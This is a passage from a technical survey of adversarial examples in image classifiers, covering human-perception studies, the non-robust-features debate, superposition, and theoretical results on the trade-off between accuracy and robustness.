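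People made more mistakes on these pictures than on unaltered ones. Poorer image quality could explain that, so the researchers also tried the same perturbations upside down. The flipped perturbations were just as strong but no longer lined up with the picture, and they caused fewer mistakes. In another test, people had to choose between two wrong labels, such as cat and dog for an airplane altered to make the networks see a dog. They picked the label the attacker wanted more than half the time. The altered pictures generally didn't fool people who had no time limit.

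Veerabadran and colleagues, several of whom had worked on the 2018 study, put the increase in errors over the upside-down control at 4 to 9 percentage points. They also found that the perturbation might cause some of this increase by covering up useful details, so their later experiments used smaller perturbations and no time limit. In one, about 390 people saw two altered copies of the same photograph, for example one altered towards "cat" and the other towards "truck". When asked which looked more like a cat, they chose the copy altered towards "cat" slightly more often than chance. The preference reversed when the question was about trucks, so people weren't just picking the more distorted copy.

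At ε = 2/255, people made the choice the attacker intended on 52% of trials, compared with 50% expected by chance. A network that was not used to make the perturbations did so on 85.3%. The effect on people grew with ε, but they still made few mistakes when asked just to name what was in a picture, with ε up to 16/255.

An earlier paper, *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, reported that people can often guess the label a machine will give an adversarial image, even one that looks like television static. But *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* found that this agreement fell to near chance when the experiments controlled for the choice of images and the labels people could pick from. Veerabadran and colleagues instead studied photographs with small changes, and the shift they found was so small that measuring it took hundreds of people.

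Part of the difference between people and machines comes from the question. When people choose which of two copies of an omelette picture looks more like a cat, both copies show the same omelette, so a faint pattern can tip the choice. When people have to name the object, they say it is an omelette, but a network's label can still follow the pattern. Inattentive participants also pull the human result towards 50%. But the network in the comparison faced the same kind of choice, so these factors explain only part of the gap.

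Veerabadran and colleagues suggest several deeper reasons. People learn from richer experience than a collection of photographs, use vision for more than naming objects, and perceive a scene as solid objects in space. The visual cortex also has many feedback connections, whereas typical image networks pass information in only one direction. Elsayed and colleagues showed people the images briefly, partly to leave little time for feedback, and the perturbations mostly stopped affecting their answers when they could look for longer.

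Feedback may make people more robust, or it may only make them too different from the networks for the perturbations to transfer. Nobody can compute a gradient through a person's brain, so every experiment on people has been a black-box attack, and a better attack might fool them more often.

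## Predictive features that a small perturbation can reverse

In ordinary training, any pattern that predicts the label helps lower the loss, even if people can't see the pattern or a tiny change to the image would reverse it. Researchers call a pattern a non-robust feature if it predicts the label on ordinary images but a permitted perturbation can reverse it. If photographs contain many such features, a network can become more accurate by relying on them and stay just as easy to fool.

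### One strong feature and many weak ones

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, described artificial data in which this must happen. Each example has a label y, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability, one strong feature and d weak ones:

x₁ = y with probability p, and −y otherwise

xᵢ = ηy + noise, for i = 2 to d + 1

Each weak feature has independent, normally distributed noise with a variance of 1. If p = 0.95, d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, the strong feature matches the label 95% of the time, while the sign of a single weak feature matches it only 51.2% of the time. But the average of all 10,000 weak features has a mean of 0.03y and a standard deviation of 1/√10,000 = 0.01. The mean is three standard deviations from zero, so the sign of the average matches the label about 99.87% of the time.

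An attacker can shift every weak feature by 2η = 0.06 against the label. This moves the mean of the average from 0.03y to −0.03y, so the average's sign matches the label only about 0.13% of the time. The shift is small compared with the noise in each weak feature, and far too small to turn x₁ from 1 to −1.

The tiny shifts add up, as in the linear explanation of Goodfellow and colleagues. The classes barely differ on any single weak feature, but together these features are the best predictor available, so training for accuracy will give them weight.

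Tsipras and colleagues proved that no classifier can avoid the problem on these data. If its clean accuracy is at least 1 − δ (δ is an error rate here), then against L-infinity changes of size 2η or more

robust accuracy ≤ δ · p / (1 − p)

With p = 0.95, the factor p / (1 − p) is 19. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy therefore has a robust accuracy of at most 19%, and one with 96% has at most 76%.

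In unaltered data, the strong feature points to the wrong label in 5 cases out of 100, while the weak features still favour the right one. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy makes at most one mistake per 100 cases, so it must follow the weak features in at least four of those five. The attacker then makes the weak features look exactly like those of the other class. They now disagree with the strong feature in 95 cases out of 100, and the strong feature is right each time, but the classifier still follows it in at most one disagreement out of five. In the other five cases, all the features point to the wrong label, so accuracy under attack is at most 95% × 1/5 = 19%.

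More training data would not help, because the theorem also covers a classifier that knows the exact probabilities. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is right 95% of the time with or without an attack. Accuracy and robustness conflict because that feature is sometimes wrong. If it were always right (p = 1), a classifier could be perfectly accurate and perfectly robust. The theorem does not establish whether the same trade-off exists for real photographs.

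Tsipras and colleagues also looked for weak features in a linear classifier that tells handwritten 5s from 7s. Ordinary training gave weight even to pixels that barely correlated with the label, some perhaps only by chance. Adversarial training gave no weight to pixels below a certain correlation. This makes sense because an attacker who can shift each pixel by ε can cancel any correlation smaller than about ε. Ordinary training on only the most strongly correlated pixels also made the classifier more robust. Adding weaker pixels raised its clean accuracy but lowered its robustness.

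### A definition that covers photographs

In a photograph, a useful pattern rarely corresponds to a single pixel. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, therefore define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, scaled to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. For two classes with labels +1 and −1,

usefulness = average of y · f(x)

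robust usefulness = average of the lowest y · f(x + δ) that a permitted δ can produce

A useful, non-robust feature has a clearly positive usefulness but a negative robust usefulness. In the example above, the values are:

| Feature | Usefulness | Robust usefulness at ε = 0.06 |
|---|---|---|
| Strong feature | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| Average of the weak features, rescaled | 0.95 | −0.95 |

Ordinary training responds only to the first column, where the fragile feature scores slightly higher.

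Ilyas and colleagues also analysed two classes with normally distributed inputs, where the most accurate classifier weights each input in proportion to the distance between the class averages divided by the variance. If the first input averages ±1 with a standard deviation of 1, and the second averages ±0.1 with a standard deviation of 0.05, the second gets 40 times the weight of the first. Adding the second input raises accuracy from 84% to 98.7%, but it cuts the distance from a typical example to the decision boundary from 1 to about 0.12. The classifier is fragile because a change that is small in L2 can be large compared with the second input's natural variation. Ilyas and colleagues proved that, for a fixed total variance, an attacker does the least extra damage when every direction varies equally.

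### Training images that keep only robust features

If non-robust features make networks fragile, removing them from the training images should make an ordinarily trained network more robust. Nobody can list these features, so Ilyas and colleagues used an adversarially trained network to decide what to keep:

1. Take a CIFAR-10 training image x, and pick another training image at random as a starting point.
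2. Change the starting image by gradient descent until the robust network's last hidden layer, from which it computes the logits, responds to it almost as it does to x.
3. Give the result the label of x, and repeat for the whole training set.
4. Train a new network on these images in the ordinary way, and test it on the original test images.

The new image contains the features the robust network uses to recognise x. Anything else left over from the starting image should be useless for predicting the label, because that image was chosen at random. As a control, the researchers built a second set the same way, using an ordinary network instead of the robust one.

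| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, L2 ε = 0.25 | Robust accuracy, L2 ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, original images | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, original images | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Ordinary, images built with the robust network | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Ordinary, images built with the ordinary network | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

Ordinary training on the first constructed set produced a network that withstood almost half of the attacks at the smaller limit. When the researchers built the set from random noise instead of other photographs, the results were similar, at 48.27% for the smaller limit and 29.40% for the larger. They attacked the resulting network with up to 2,500 steps of PGD and with the Carlini-Wagner loss. Its accuracy levelled off at 48.27%, so a weak attack probably does not explain the result.

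Networks were trained in the ordinary way on both constructed sets, and only the images differed. Fragility therefore can't come from the architecture or the training procedure alone. Getting robustness this way still depends on adversarial training, because the images came from an adversarially trained network. Much of that network's robustness also failed to carry over, partly because the constructed images differ from ordinary photographs. Robust accuracy at ε = 0.25 was 62.49% on unseen test images constructed in the same way, compared with 48.27% on ordinary ones.

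### Learning from perturbations with the wrong labels

The second experiment tested whether the patterns in adversarial perturbations help to classify ordinary images. Ilyas and colleagues trained an ordinary network and used PGD to alter each training image until the network gave it a chosen wrong label. They then labeled each altered image with that wrong label, trained a new network on these images, and tested it on unaltered images with their true labels.

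In one version, they chose the wrong label at random. In the other, they always used the next class in the list, so every cat was labelled "deer" and every dog "frog". The changes were small (an L2 limit of 0.5 on CIFAR-10), and the images simply looked mislabelled. The researchers repeated the experiment on a version of ImageNet that groups some animal classes into nine larger ones, such as dogs, frogs and insects.

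| Training set | Test accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Test accuracy, grouped ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered towards a random class | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered towards the next class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would give 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The next-class version is the harder test because the visible content of its images is misleading. Every training image labelled "deer" shows a cat, so a network that learned from the visible content would call test cats "deer" and get nearly everything wrong. This network was right 43.7% of the time and gave the next class 16.2% of the time, so it had learned more from the perturbations than from the visible content.

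Ilyas and colleagues then repeated the experiment, making the perturbations with an adversarially trained network, which changes of this size usually fail to fool. A new network trained on those images gave the true label for only 5.8% of test images and the next class for 65.5%. Because the perturbations contained no useful patterns, the new network had learned from the visible animals instead.

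Overfitting alone can't explain these results. If a network had learned quirks of its own training images that were unrelated to the classes in general, its perturbations would contain those quirks, and a new network trained on them would fail on new photographs. But the new networks classified the new CIFAR-10 test images that Recht and colleagues had collected with 55% accuracy for the random version and 44% for the next-class version.

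### How shared features explain transfer

Networks trained on similar photographs can learn the same predictive patterns. If two networks rely on the same non-robust feature, a perturbation that reverses it will fool both, even if their weights and architectures differ. Tsipras and colleagues point out that, in the example with 10,000 weak features, shifting those features against the label works against every classifier trained on samples from the same distribution.

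Ilyas and colleagues tested the explanation with five architectures. They trained each one on the next-class images made with a ResNet-50. They also measured how often adversarial examples made for the ResNet-50 fooled an ordinarily trained network of each architecture. The architectures that learned most from the perturbations were also fooled most often. Five architectures are a small sample, but the same pattern appeared when they counted an attack as successful only if it produced the chosen label.

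### Objections in Distill

*A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019), published in the online machine-learning journal Distill, collects six comments on these experiments. The original team replied to each in *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019).

*Robust Feature Leakage*, a comment by Gabriel Goh, examines the random-label version. Suppose a robust feature is 1 for cats and −1 for dogs. After random relabelling, it averages zero in both groups. But if the attack can move it by 0.1 towards the new label, it will average 0.1 among images labelled "cat" and −0.1 among those labelled "dog". A new network could learn from this small difference and then use the robust feature to classify real cats and dogs. Goh found that such leakage accounts for a small amount of test accuracy. It cannot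 account for the next-class result, because there the robust features strongly indicate the wrong label and a small perturbation can't reverse them. Engstrom and colleagues said they had designed that version partly for this reason.

In *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, Wallace (2019) showed that a network can learn from wrongly labelled images even when the images are not perturbed. He trained a network for two epochs, until it had 63.1% test accuracy, and had it label the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images. He kept only the 18,768 images it got wrong, with their wrong labels. A new network trained on these alone reached 49.7% accuracy on the ordinary test set. In another experiment, he used a network trained on MNIST's handwritten digits to label pictures of clothing, so a dress might be labelled "8". A new network trained on the clothing pictures with these labels classified 91.04%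 of handwritten digits correctly.

Wallace concluded that both his experiments and those of Ilyas and colleagues are cases of distillation, in which one network learns to imitate another from its outputs. A network's mistakes contain information about what it has learned. For example, if it labels a horse on grass a "frog", the mistake shows that it associates green backgrounds with frogs.

This makes it less surprising that a network trained on mislabelled images can be accurate, and it somewhat weakens the random-label result. In the next-class version, however, the new label depends only on the true class, so the labels contain no information about the first network, and anything the new network learned from it must have come through the perturbations. Engstrom and colleagues accept the term "distillation" but argue that it supports their account, because copying a network's features helps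 on new photographs only if those features are useful there.

### Adversarial examples without useful features

In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) built adversarial examples that fool one network but are not useful for training others. He trained a ResNet-18 as the target and ten more from different random starting weights. His attack lowered the target's loss for the wrong label while lowering the other ten networks' average loss for the true label, so it avoided changes that would also fool those ten. He then repeated the next-class experiment with L-infinity perturbations of 8/255 and L2 perturbations of 2.5.

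| Attack | Success on the target | Success on a new network | True labels after training on the examples | Next-class labels after training on the examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, L-infinity | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's, L-infinity | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| PGD, L2 | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran's, L2 | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

His examples fooled the target almost as often as ordinary PGD did, but rarely fooled a new network. A network trained on them learned only the misleading visible content. So the target had weaknesses of its own as well as ones it shared with other networks.

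The two PGD rows reproduce the original finding in a weaker form. In both, accuracy on the true labels was well above chance, even though the visible content suggested a different label. But with L-infinity perturbations, the network predicted the next class more often than the true one. The preference for perturbations over visible content that Ilyas and colleagues found therefore depends on the attack and its settings.

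Nakkiran also described data with no fragile patterns. The images are entirely black or entirely white apart from slight pixel noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. A simple linear rule withstands L-infinity changes of up to 0.9 on these images. He trained a ResNet-18 on 10,000 of them until it fitted 99.9% of the training labels, including the wrong ones. A change of 0.01 could then flip its prediction on almost every test image. The network had been robust after one pass through the data, before it fitted the wrong labels. Tanay and Griffin's linear classifiers became fragile in a similar way, by fitting images that no rule could classify.

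Engstrom and colleagues replied that they had never meant to deny such cases, only to claim that useful non-robust features exist, so that a network with no "bugs" would still be vulnerable. They also noted that Nakkiran's examples fit their account of transfer, since perturbations that other networks cannot learn from also fail to fool those networks. His method partly guarantees this result, because it removes whatever the other ten networks respond to. Still, the result suggests that the part of a perturbation that transfers and the part that a new network learns from are largely the same.

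Two comments questioned the definition of useful, non-robust features. Nakkiran called it vacuous because for any robust feature there is a non-robust function with the same values on all real data. *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (Goh, 2019) constructs a feature by adding a useless, fragile one to a useful, robust one. The sum meets the definition because it predicts the label and an attacker can reverse it by changing the fragile part, even though that part does not predict the label.

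The experiments are a stricter test than the definition. If real networks relied only on mixtures like Goh's, the perturbations in the next-class images would reverse only the useless part, and a new network trained on those images would learn to associate the robust part with the wrong label. It would then fail on ordinary test images, as the networks trained on Nakkiran's examples did. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), which discusses the philosophical side of the debate, concludes that the initial sceptics eventually replicated and extended the findings. That is a fair summary for the main experiment, but Nakkiran's results also showed that the same network can have both kinds of weakness.

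The next-class experiment also suggests a way to sabotage training. Nakkiran noted that an attacker could change the images imperceptibly and leave all the labels correct. Based on the original CIFAR-10 figures, a network trained on the altered images would assign 43.7% of ordinary test images to the previous class in the list, for example labeling dogs as "deer".

### Whether the features are useful in other ways

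A feature that predicts human labels may not be useful for other tasks. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) objects that Ilyas and colleagues judged usefulness only in networks trained to reproduce labels, and proposes measuring it across several training paradigms. A network can also learn without labels, for instance by filling in hidden parts of pictures, and a feature that describes something real about a cat should help there too.

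A non-robust feature that failed this broader test would look more like a shortcut for predicting labels than a property of the animal. It could still explain why image classifiers are fragile, because training a classifier to predict labels encourages it to use the shortcut. The objection is therefore mainly to the word "feature", which may suggest too much.

Ilyas and colleagues also described non-robust features as incomprehensible to people, but later evidence qualifies that claim. In *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations*, Menn, Feng and colleagues (2023) suspected that noise peculiar to each network hides recognisable shapes. They attacked 200 ImageNet photographs with 270 networks, using ten slightly noisy copies of each photograph, and averaged the 2,700 perturbations for each one. For a gradient attack that aimed at any wrong label, the average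 often showed an inverted outline of the object. Adding this average to the photograph lowers the contrast of the parts that identify the object.

People who saw only the averaged perturbations, enhanced for visibility, picked the right object from a list of 20 80.7% of the time, compared with 5% by chance. The averaged perturbations also fooled networks more often. At ε = 0.02, they reduced the mean accuracy of four test networks from 81.8% to 13.2%, while perturbations from a single ResNet-50 reduced it to 63.3%. Averaging cancels what is peculiar to each network and leaves what many share, so these results fit the feature account of transfer.

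Menn and colleagues then split the averaged perturbations into the parts inside and outside the object's outline. Depending on the attack, the inside part alone reduced accuracy to between 32.2% and 37.0%, and the outside part alone only to between 60.6% and 69.0%. Some of what an attacker changes is therefore a faint version of features that people also use, but a network's answer can depend on these features even when they are too faint for people to notice.

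### Features that share neurons

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) attributes adversarial examples to superposition, in which a network layer represents more features than it has neurons, so several features share the same neurons. Each feature corresponds to a direction in the space of the layer's activations. A layer with 500 neurons has room for only 500 directions at right angles to one another, but it can fit many more if the angles can differ slightly from 90 degrees.

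The overlaps give an attacker an indirect route. Suppose the network detects dogs by measuring the activations along one direction, and 100 other features each overlap with that direction by 0.1. If the attacker raises each of those features by 0.1, the dog reading goes up by

100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1

although nothing in the image has become more like a dog. The arithmetic resembles that of the linear explanation, but the small contributions come from overlaps inside the network instead of from weak evidence in the pixels. In ordinary photographs few of these features are active at once, so the overlaps do little harm to clean accuracy.

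On this view, a network could learn only sensible features and still be easy to fool, because the features overlap too much in how they are stored. Larger networks would not necessarily be less vulnerable, since their extra neurons may store more features. Superposition occurs in toy models, which are small networks simple enough for researchers to trace each feature. That makes the account plausible, but it does not show how much of a full-sized image classifier's vulnerability comes from overlap.

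The next-class experiment is a hard test for the superposition account. If the overlaps between features were specific to one network, perturbations that exploit them should behave like Nakkiran's, which don't transfer to other networks and don't help a new network learn to classify ordinary images. But ordinary PGD perturbations do transfer, and a new network trained on images containing them can learn to classify ordinary images. Superposition could still explain these results if networks trained on similar photographs arrange their features in similar ways, so that the same features overlap in each.

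## Whether robustness must cost accuracy

When researchers write about a trade-off between accuracy and robustness, they may mean any of three claims:

1. Accuracy does not bring robustness.
2. Current methods trade one for the other. Training that makes a network harder to fool also makes it less accurate on unaltered images.
3. No classifier could have both on the data in question, whatever its design or training.

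The experiments described so far show that accurate image classifiers can fail on adversarial examples, and measurements of adversarial training suggest that it lowers accuracy on unmodified images. Neither finding implies that a robust classifier must be less accurate. Tsipras and colleagues proved that only for their artificial data.

Liu (2026), in *Fundamental questions on robustness and accuracy for classical and quantum learning algorithms*, warns that mixing definitions of robustness produces claims that only seem to contradict each other. Robust accuracy compares the model's answer on the altered image with the original's true label. Prediction-change robustness compares it with the model's answer on the original, so the program that always answers "cat" scores 100%, compared with 10% for robust accuracy. Error-region robustness compares it with the true label of the altered image.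 If ε is large enough to turn an image of a cat into one of a real dog, a classifier that then answers "dog" is right by this measure but wrong by robust accuracy, the usual one.

### Natural error and boundary error

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split the robust error of a classifier into two parts:

robust error = natural error + boundary error

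Natural error is the share of unaltered images that the classifier gets wrong. Boundary error is the share that it gets right but that lie within ε of its decision boundary. The undefended network at the bottom of the RobustBench table has a natural error of 5.22% and a boundary error of 94.78%.

This equation holds for every classifier, since an image that fails the robust test was either misclassified from the start or misclassified after a permitted change. It does not show that reducing one part increases the other. One of the paper's illustrations shows two decision boundaries that both classify every training point correctly, but one has a much lower robust error.

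To show that a conflict is possible, Zhang and colleagues divide the line from 0 to 1 into strips of width ε with alternating labels, and draw points evenly from it:

| Classifier | Natural error | Boundary error | Robust error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the strips exactly | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Always answers "positive" | 50% | 0% | 50% |

Every point in this example lies within ε of the other class, so a classifier that labels the strips correctly can't be robust. But moving a point into the next strip also changes its true label, which an adversarial perturbation must not do, so ε is too large for this data.

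The decomposition led to a training method called TRADES, which minimises the average of

φ(f(x) · y) + max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of φ(f(x) · f(x + δ) / λ)

Here y is the true label, +1 or −1, and the sign of the score f(x) is the classifier's answer. The loss φ is high when its argument is negative. The first term rewards correct answers on unaltered images, and the second penalises answers that change when the image is altered slightly. A larger λ puts more weight on accuracy.

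Zhang and colleagues proved that two terms of this kind limit how far the robust error can exceed the lowest possible natural error. They also showed that this limit is tight for some data distributions. These results justify the training method, but they are not evidence that photographs follow one of those distributions.

### Errors in high-dimensional spaces

Some arguments that adversarial examples are unavoidable rely on concentration of measure. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) explains that in many high-dimensional spaces, most of the probability lies very close to any sufficiently large set. If the misclassified points form such a set, almost every point is close to one of them.

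In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) studied this with two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii of 1 and 1.3. The classifier had to tell which sphere a point was on. After training on 50 million points, a network with two hidden layers made no errors on 20 million new ones. PGD still found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from points on the inner sphere, while restricted to the sphere's surface so that the true label couldn't change. By comparison, the two closest of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

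They proved that if a classifier gets a share μ of the inner sphere wrong, the average distance from a random point to the nearest error is at most about

Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) / √n

where n is the number of dimensions and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into standard deviations on the bell curve. In 500 dimensions, an error rate of 1% allows an average distance of about 0.10, and an error rate of one in a million allows about 0.21. Making ten thousand times fewer errors therefore only doubles the distance. The limit applies to every classifier, because almost all of a high-dimensional sphere's surface lies near the equator, whichever point serves as the pole. Even the most compact region of errors, a cap around one pole, has to reach almost to the equator to cover 1% of the surface.

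On the spheres, fewer errors allow more robustness, and a classifier with no errors has no adversarial examples, so this theorem does not describe a trade-off between the two goals. Gilmer and colleagues trained a simple quadratic network on a constant supply of new points, and it reached this perfect solution. When they limited it to a million training points, it made no errors on 20 million random test points but still had adversarial examples. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes a different method that, after training on a modest amount of data, classifies the spheres almost perfectly even under attack.

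The theorem also doesn't carry over to handwritten digits. Gilmer and colleagues constructed a set that contains about 1% of MNIST images but lies at an average distance of 6.59 from the digits. An ordinary convolutional network with an error rate of 0.7% had errors at an average distance of 1.3. MNIST images vary mostly along a few directions, whereas the sphere is equally wide in all of them, so errors on MNIST can lie much farther away. The geometry of MNIST therefore allows far more robustness at the same accuracy.

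Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, proved a related result for images with pixel values between 0 and 1. They consider a class that the classifier assigns to at most half of all possible images. A random image of that class is either already misclassified or has a point with a different label within an L2 distance of ε, with probability at least

1 − U · exp(−2πε²) / (2πε)

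U is the highest density of the class relative to an even spread over all possible images. If the class is spread evenly, U is 1, and at least 99.97% of its images are misclassified or vulnerable at ε = 1.

Photographs don't fill the space evenly, and even slight unevenness can greatly weaken the theorem's guarantee. Suppose the CIFAR-10 images of a class avoid just the top 1% of each colour value's range and fill the rest evenly. Then U is (1/0.99)³⁰⁷², or about 2.6 × 10¹³, and the formula guarantees nothing until ε exceeds about 2.1, while the usual limits for CIFAR-10 allow L2 changes of at most 1.74. Real photographs are far more concentrated than in this example, because neighbouring pixels tend to be similar, so the theorem guarantees nothing at the limits researchers use.

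Shafahi and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem gives no guarantee when U is very large, and that U is infinite if images lie on a surface with fewer dimensions than the whole space. They suggest adding slight noise to each pixel, which makes U finite, though it may still be extremely large. The guarantee is even weaker for L-infinity, because only values of ε below 1 matter.

Shafahi and colleagues also proved that higher resolution does not by itself make robustness harder. If every pixel of a digit becomes a block of two by two identical pixels, the L2 change needed to reach the same limit doubles, and so does the norm of the image. This agrees with Tanay and Griffin's experiment on enlarged digits. CIFAR-10 images have about as many values as MNIST digits enlarged in this way, but networks trained on CIFAR-10 were much easier to fool, even after adversarial training. Shafahi and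 colleagues suspect that more varied images have a lower U, which would lower the limit on robustness. However, the comparison covers only particular networks, so it can't show whether the limit is lower or the training problem is harder. Shafahi and colleagues conclude that asking whether adversarial examples are inevitable is "ill-posed", since the answer depends on the data, the norm and the attacker's strength.

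### Distances between classes

If images of different classes are far enough apart, a small perturbation cannot turn an image of one class into an image of another. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, measured the L-infinity distance from each image to the nearest image with a different label. The table gives the smallest distance in each dataset. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, and Restricted ImageNet is a subset of ImageNet classes.

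| Dataset | Smallest distance between training images | Smallest distance from a test to a training image | Twice the usual ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.062 |
| SVHN | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.062 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.01 |

The figures for SVHN and Restricted ImageNet leave out a few very noisy images and duplicates with conflicting labels. All the distances are greater than 2ε, so the permitted regions around images of different classes do not overlap.

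Yang and colleagues proved that a classifier can be both accurate and robust if images of different classes are more than 2ε apart, where ε is the largest change allowed to an image. Their classifier assigns each image to the class of the nearest image in the data. In CIFAR-10, images of different classes are at least 0.212 apart, and the usual ε is 0.031. An altered image is therefore at most 0.031 from its own class and at least 0.212 − 0.031 = 0.181 from any other, so its label stays correct. The classifier's scores also change gradually near the data, so Yang and colleagues recommend training methods that encourage this smoothness.

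The proof requires knowing every possible image of each class, so nobody can build its classifier from the training images alone. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that distances within a sample do not establish the distances between the full classes. This limitation is serious because a sample from the artificial data of Tsipras and colleagues would pass the same test, although no classifier can be both accurate and robust on those data. With 10,000 noisy features, even the closest of a billion pairs of examples would typically differ by about 4 in some feature, while 2ε is 0.12. The classes still overlap, because the noise could produce any combination of values in either class. The measured distances are compatible with an accurate, robust classifier for photographs but don't prove that one exists outside the sample.

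### Learning robustness from limited data

Even if such a classifier exists, the training data may not contain enough information to find it. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) studied two classes whose examples are normally distributed around means θ and −θ in d dimensions, with standard deviation σ in each dimension. Each coordinate of θ is about 1 in size, and σ may be as large as a constant times d^(1/4). One labelled example is then enough to learn a classifier with 99% clean accuracy. Learning a classifier that is robust to L-infinity perturbations up to a fixed size takes on the order of √d examples, and no learning algorithm can improve on this by more than a logarithmic factor.

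A calculation with d = 10,000 and σ = 5 shows where √d comes from. If the classifier uses a single example as its weights, the noise in any one dimension is much larger than the class average, but over 10,000 dimensions it mostly cancels, and clean accuracy exceeds 99.9%. The noise in the weights does not cancel under attack, because an attacker can change the score by ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values. At ε = 0.25, robust accuracy is only about one half. Averaging √d = 100 examples reduces the noise in the weights from 5 to 0.5, and nearly all new examples are then classified correctly under the same attack.

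Schmidt and colleagues found that the answer depends on the data. In a second model, each feature is either +1 or −1, and a classifier that first rounds every feature to the nearer value can again learn to be robust from one example. MNIST is similar, since most of its pixels are almost black or almost white. Adding such a rounding step to an ordinary network made it nearly as robust as the best MNIST defenses at ε = 0.1, but this method does not work for photographs.

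On CIFAR-10, a network trained on adversarial examples correctly classified nearly all of its training images under attack. On test images, its accuracy was about 87% without an attack but only 47% under attack. The network therefore had enough capacity to be robust on the images it had seen, and mainly failed to extend that robustness to new ones. This fits the theory, but it doesn't show that CIFAR-10 needs √3,072 ≈ 55 times as many images, because that factor comes from the Gaussian model.

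*Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) distinguishes more sharply between whether a robust classifier exists and whether an algorithm can learn it. For any training set size, the paper constructs a family of data distributions that each have a classifier with 100% robust accuracy. One algorithm always learns a classifier with 100% clean accuracy, but every learning algorithm averages less than 51% robust accuracy over the family. These distributions are artificial, but they show that an algorithm that learns an accurate classifier cannot always learn a robust one, even when one exists.

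Additional training images may not need human labels. The second term of the TRADES loss compares two of the network's outputs, so computing it doesn't require the true label. Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) studied robust self-training, in which a network trained in the ordinary way labels the additional images. Yang and colleagues found that robust self-training, TRADES and standard adversarial training were the most robust methods they tested, but all three did much better on training images than on test images. Adding dropout narrowed this gap for TRADES and robust self-training and improved both clean and robust test accuracy, so the networks trained without dropout had not reached an unavoidable trade-off between the two.

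### How many parameters a smooth fit needs

The size of the network may also limit robustness. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, measure smoothness by the Lipschitz constant L, the greatest rate at which a function's output can change with its input. For a function with p parameters that fits n training examples in d dimensions, they proved that, up to constants and logarithms,

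L ≥ √(nd / p)

Fitting n examples normally takes about n parameters, but fitting them with a small L takes about nd.

The proof treats part of each label as random. A single smooth function in a high-dimensional space stays close to its average almost everywhere, so the chance that it matches the random parts of all n labels is only about exp(−nd/L²). A model with p parameters can represent roughly exp(p) distinct functions, so p must be at least about nd/L² for one of them to fit.

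For MNIST, nd is about 47 million. Bubeck and Sellke guess that digits have an effective dimension between 15 and 150, which lowers the requirement to between one and ten million parameters. In the experiments of Mądry and colleagues, robust accuracy on MNIST jumped from about 10% to 90% at roughly 200,000 parameters and reached 95% at about three million. By the same reasoning, a robust ImageNet classifier would need 10 to 100 billion parameters. Robustly trained networks at the time had at most about one billion. Bubeck and Sellke call these comparisons highly speculative.

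Three of the law's assumptions are doubtful for photographs. The law requires the model to fit a random component in the labels, so it would not apply if training stopped before the model memorised that component. It bounds the model's steepest slope anywhere, whereas robust accuracy depends only on the model's behaviour near real images. It also requires isoperimetry, the property that every smooth function stays close to its average on most of the data. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) drops this assumption and obtains the weaker bound √(n/p), under which about n parameters may be enough.

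Bubeck and Sellke left open how their law relates to robustness on new images. *Does Order Matter* (More, Das and colleagues, 2026) proves that a sufficiently smooth function that fits the random part of its training labels must have a higher robust loss on new data than on its training data. The paper's general lower bound on L grows only as n^(1/d). For the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, n^(1/d) is about 1.004, so the bound is almost uninformative for such images.

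Whichever version holds, having many parameters is at most a necessary condition for robustness. Training a large network only for accuracy does not require it to be smooth, so the law does not imply that scale alone will make a network robust.

### How far the decision boundary must move

Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026), in *On the Tradeoff between Robustness and Geometric Accuracy in Adversarial Training*, ask how much a robust classifier must differ from the Bayes classifier, which gives each input its more probable label and is the best possible classifier when there is no attacker. Geometric accuracy is the distance between the decision boundaries of the Bayes classifier and the classifier with the lowest robust error. They measure it by taking the regions that the two classifiers assign to the same class and finding how far any point in one region can be from the other region.

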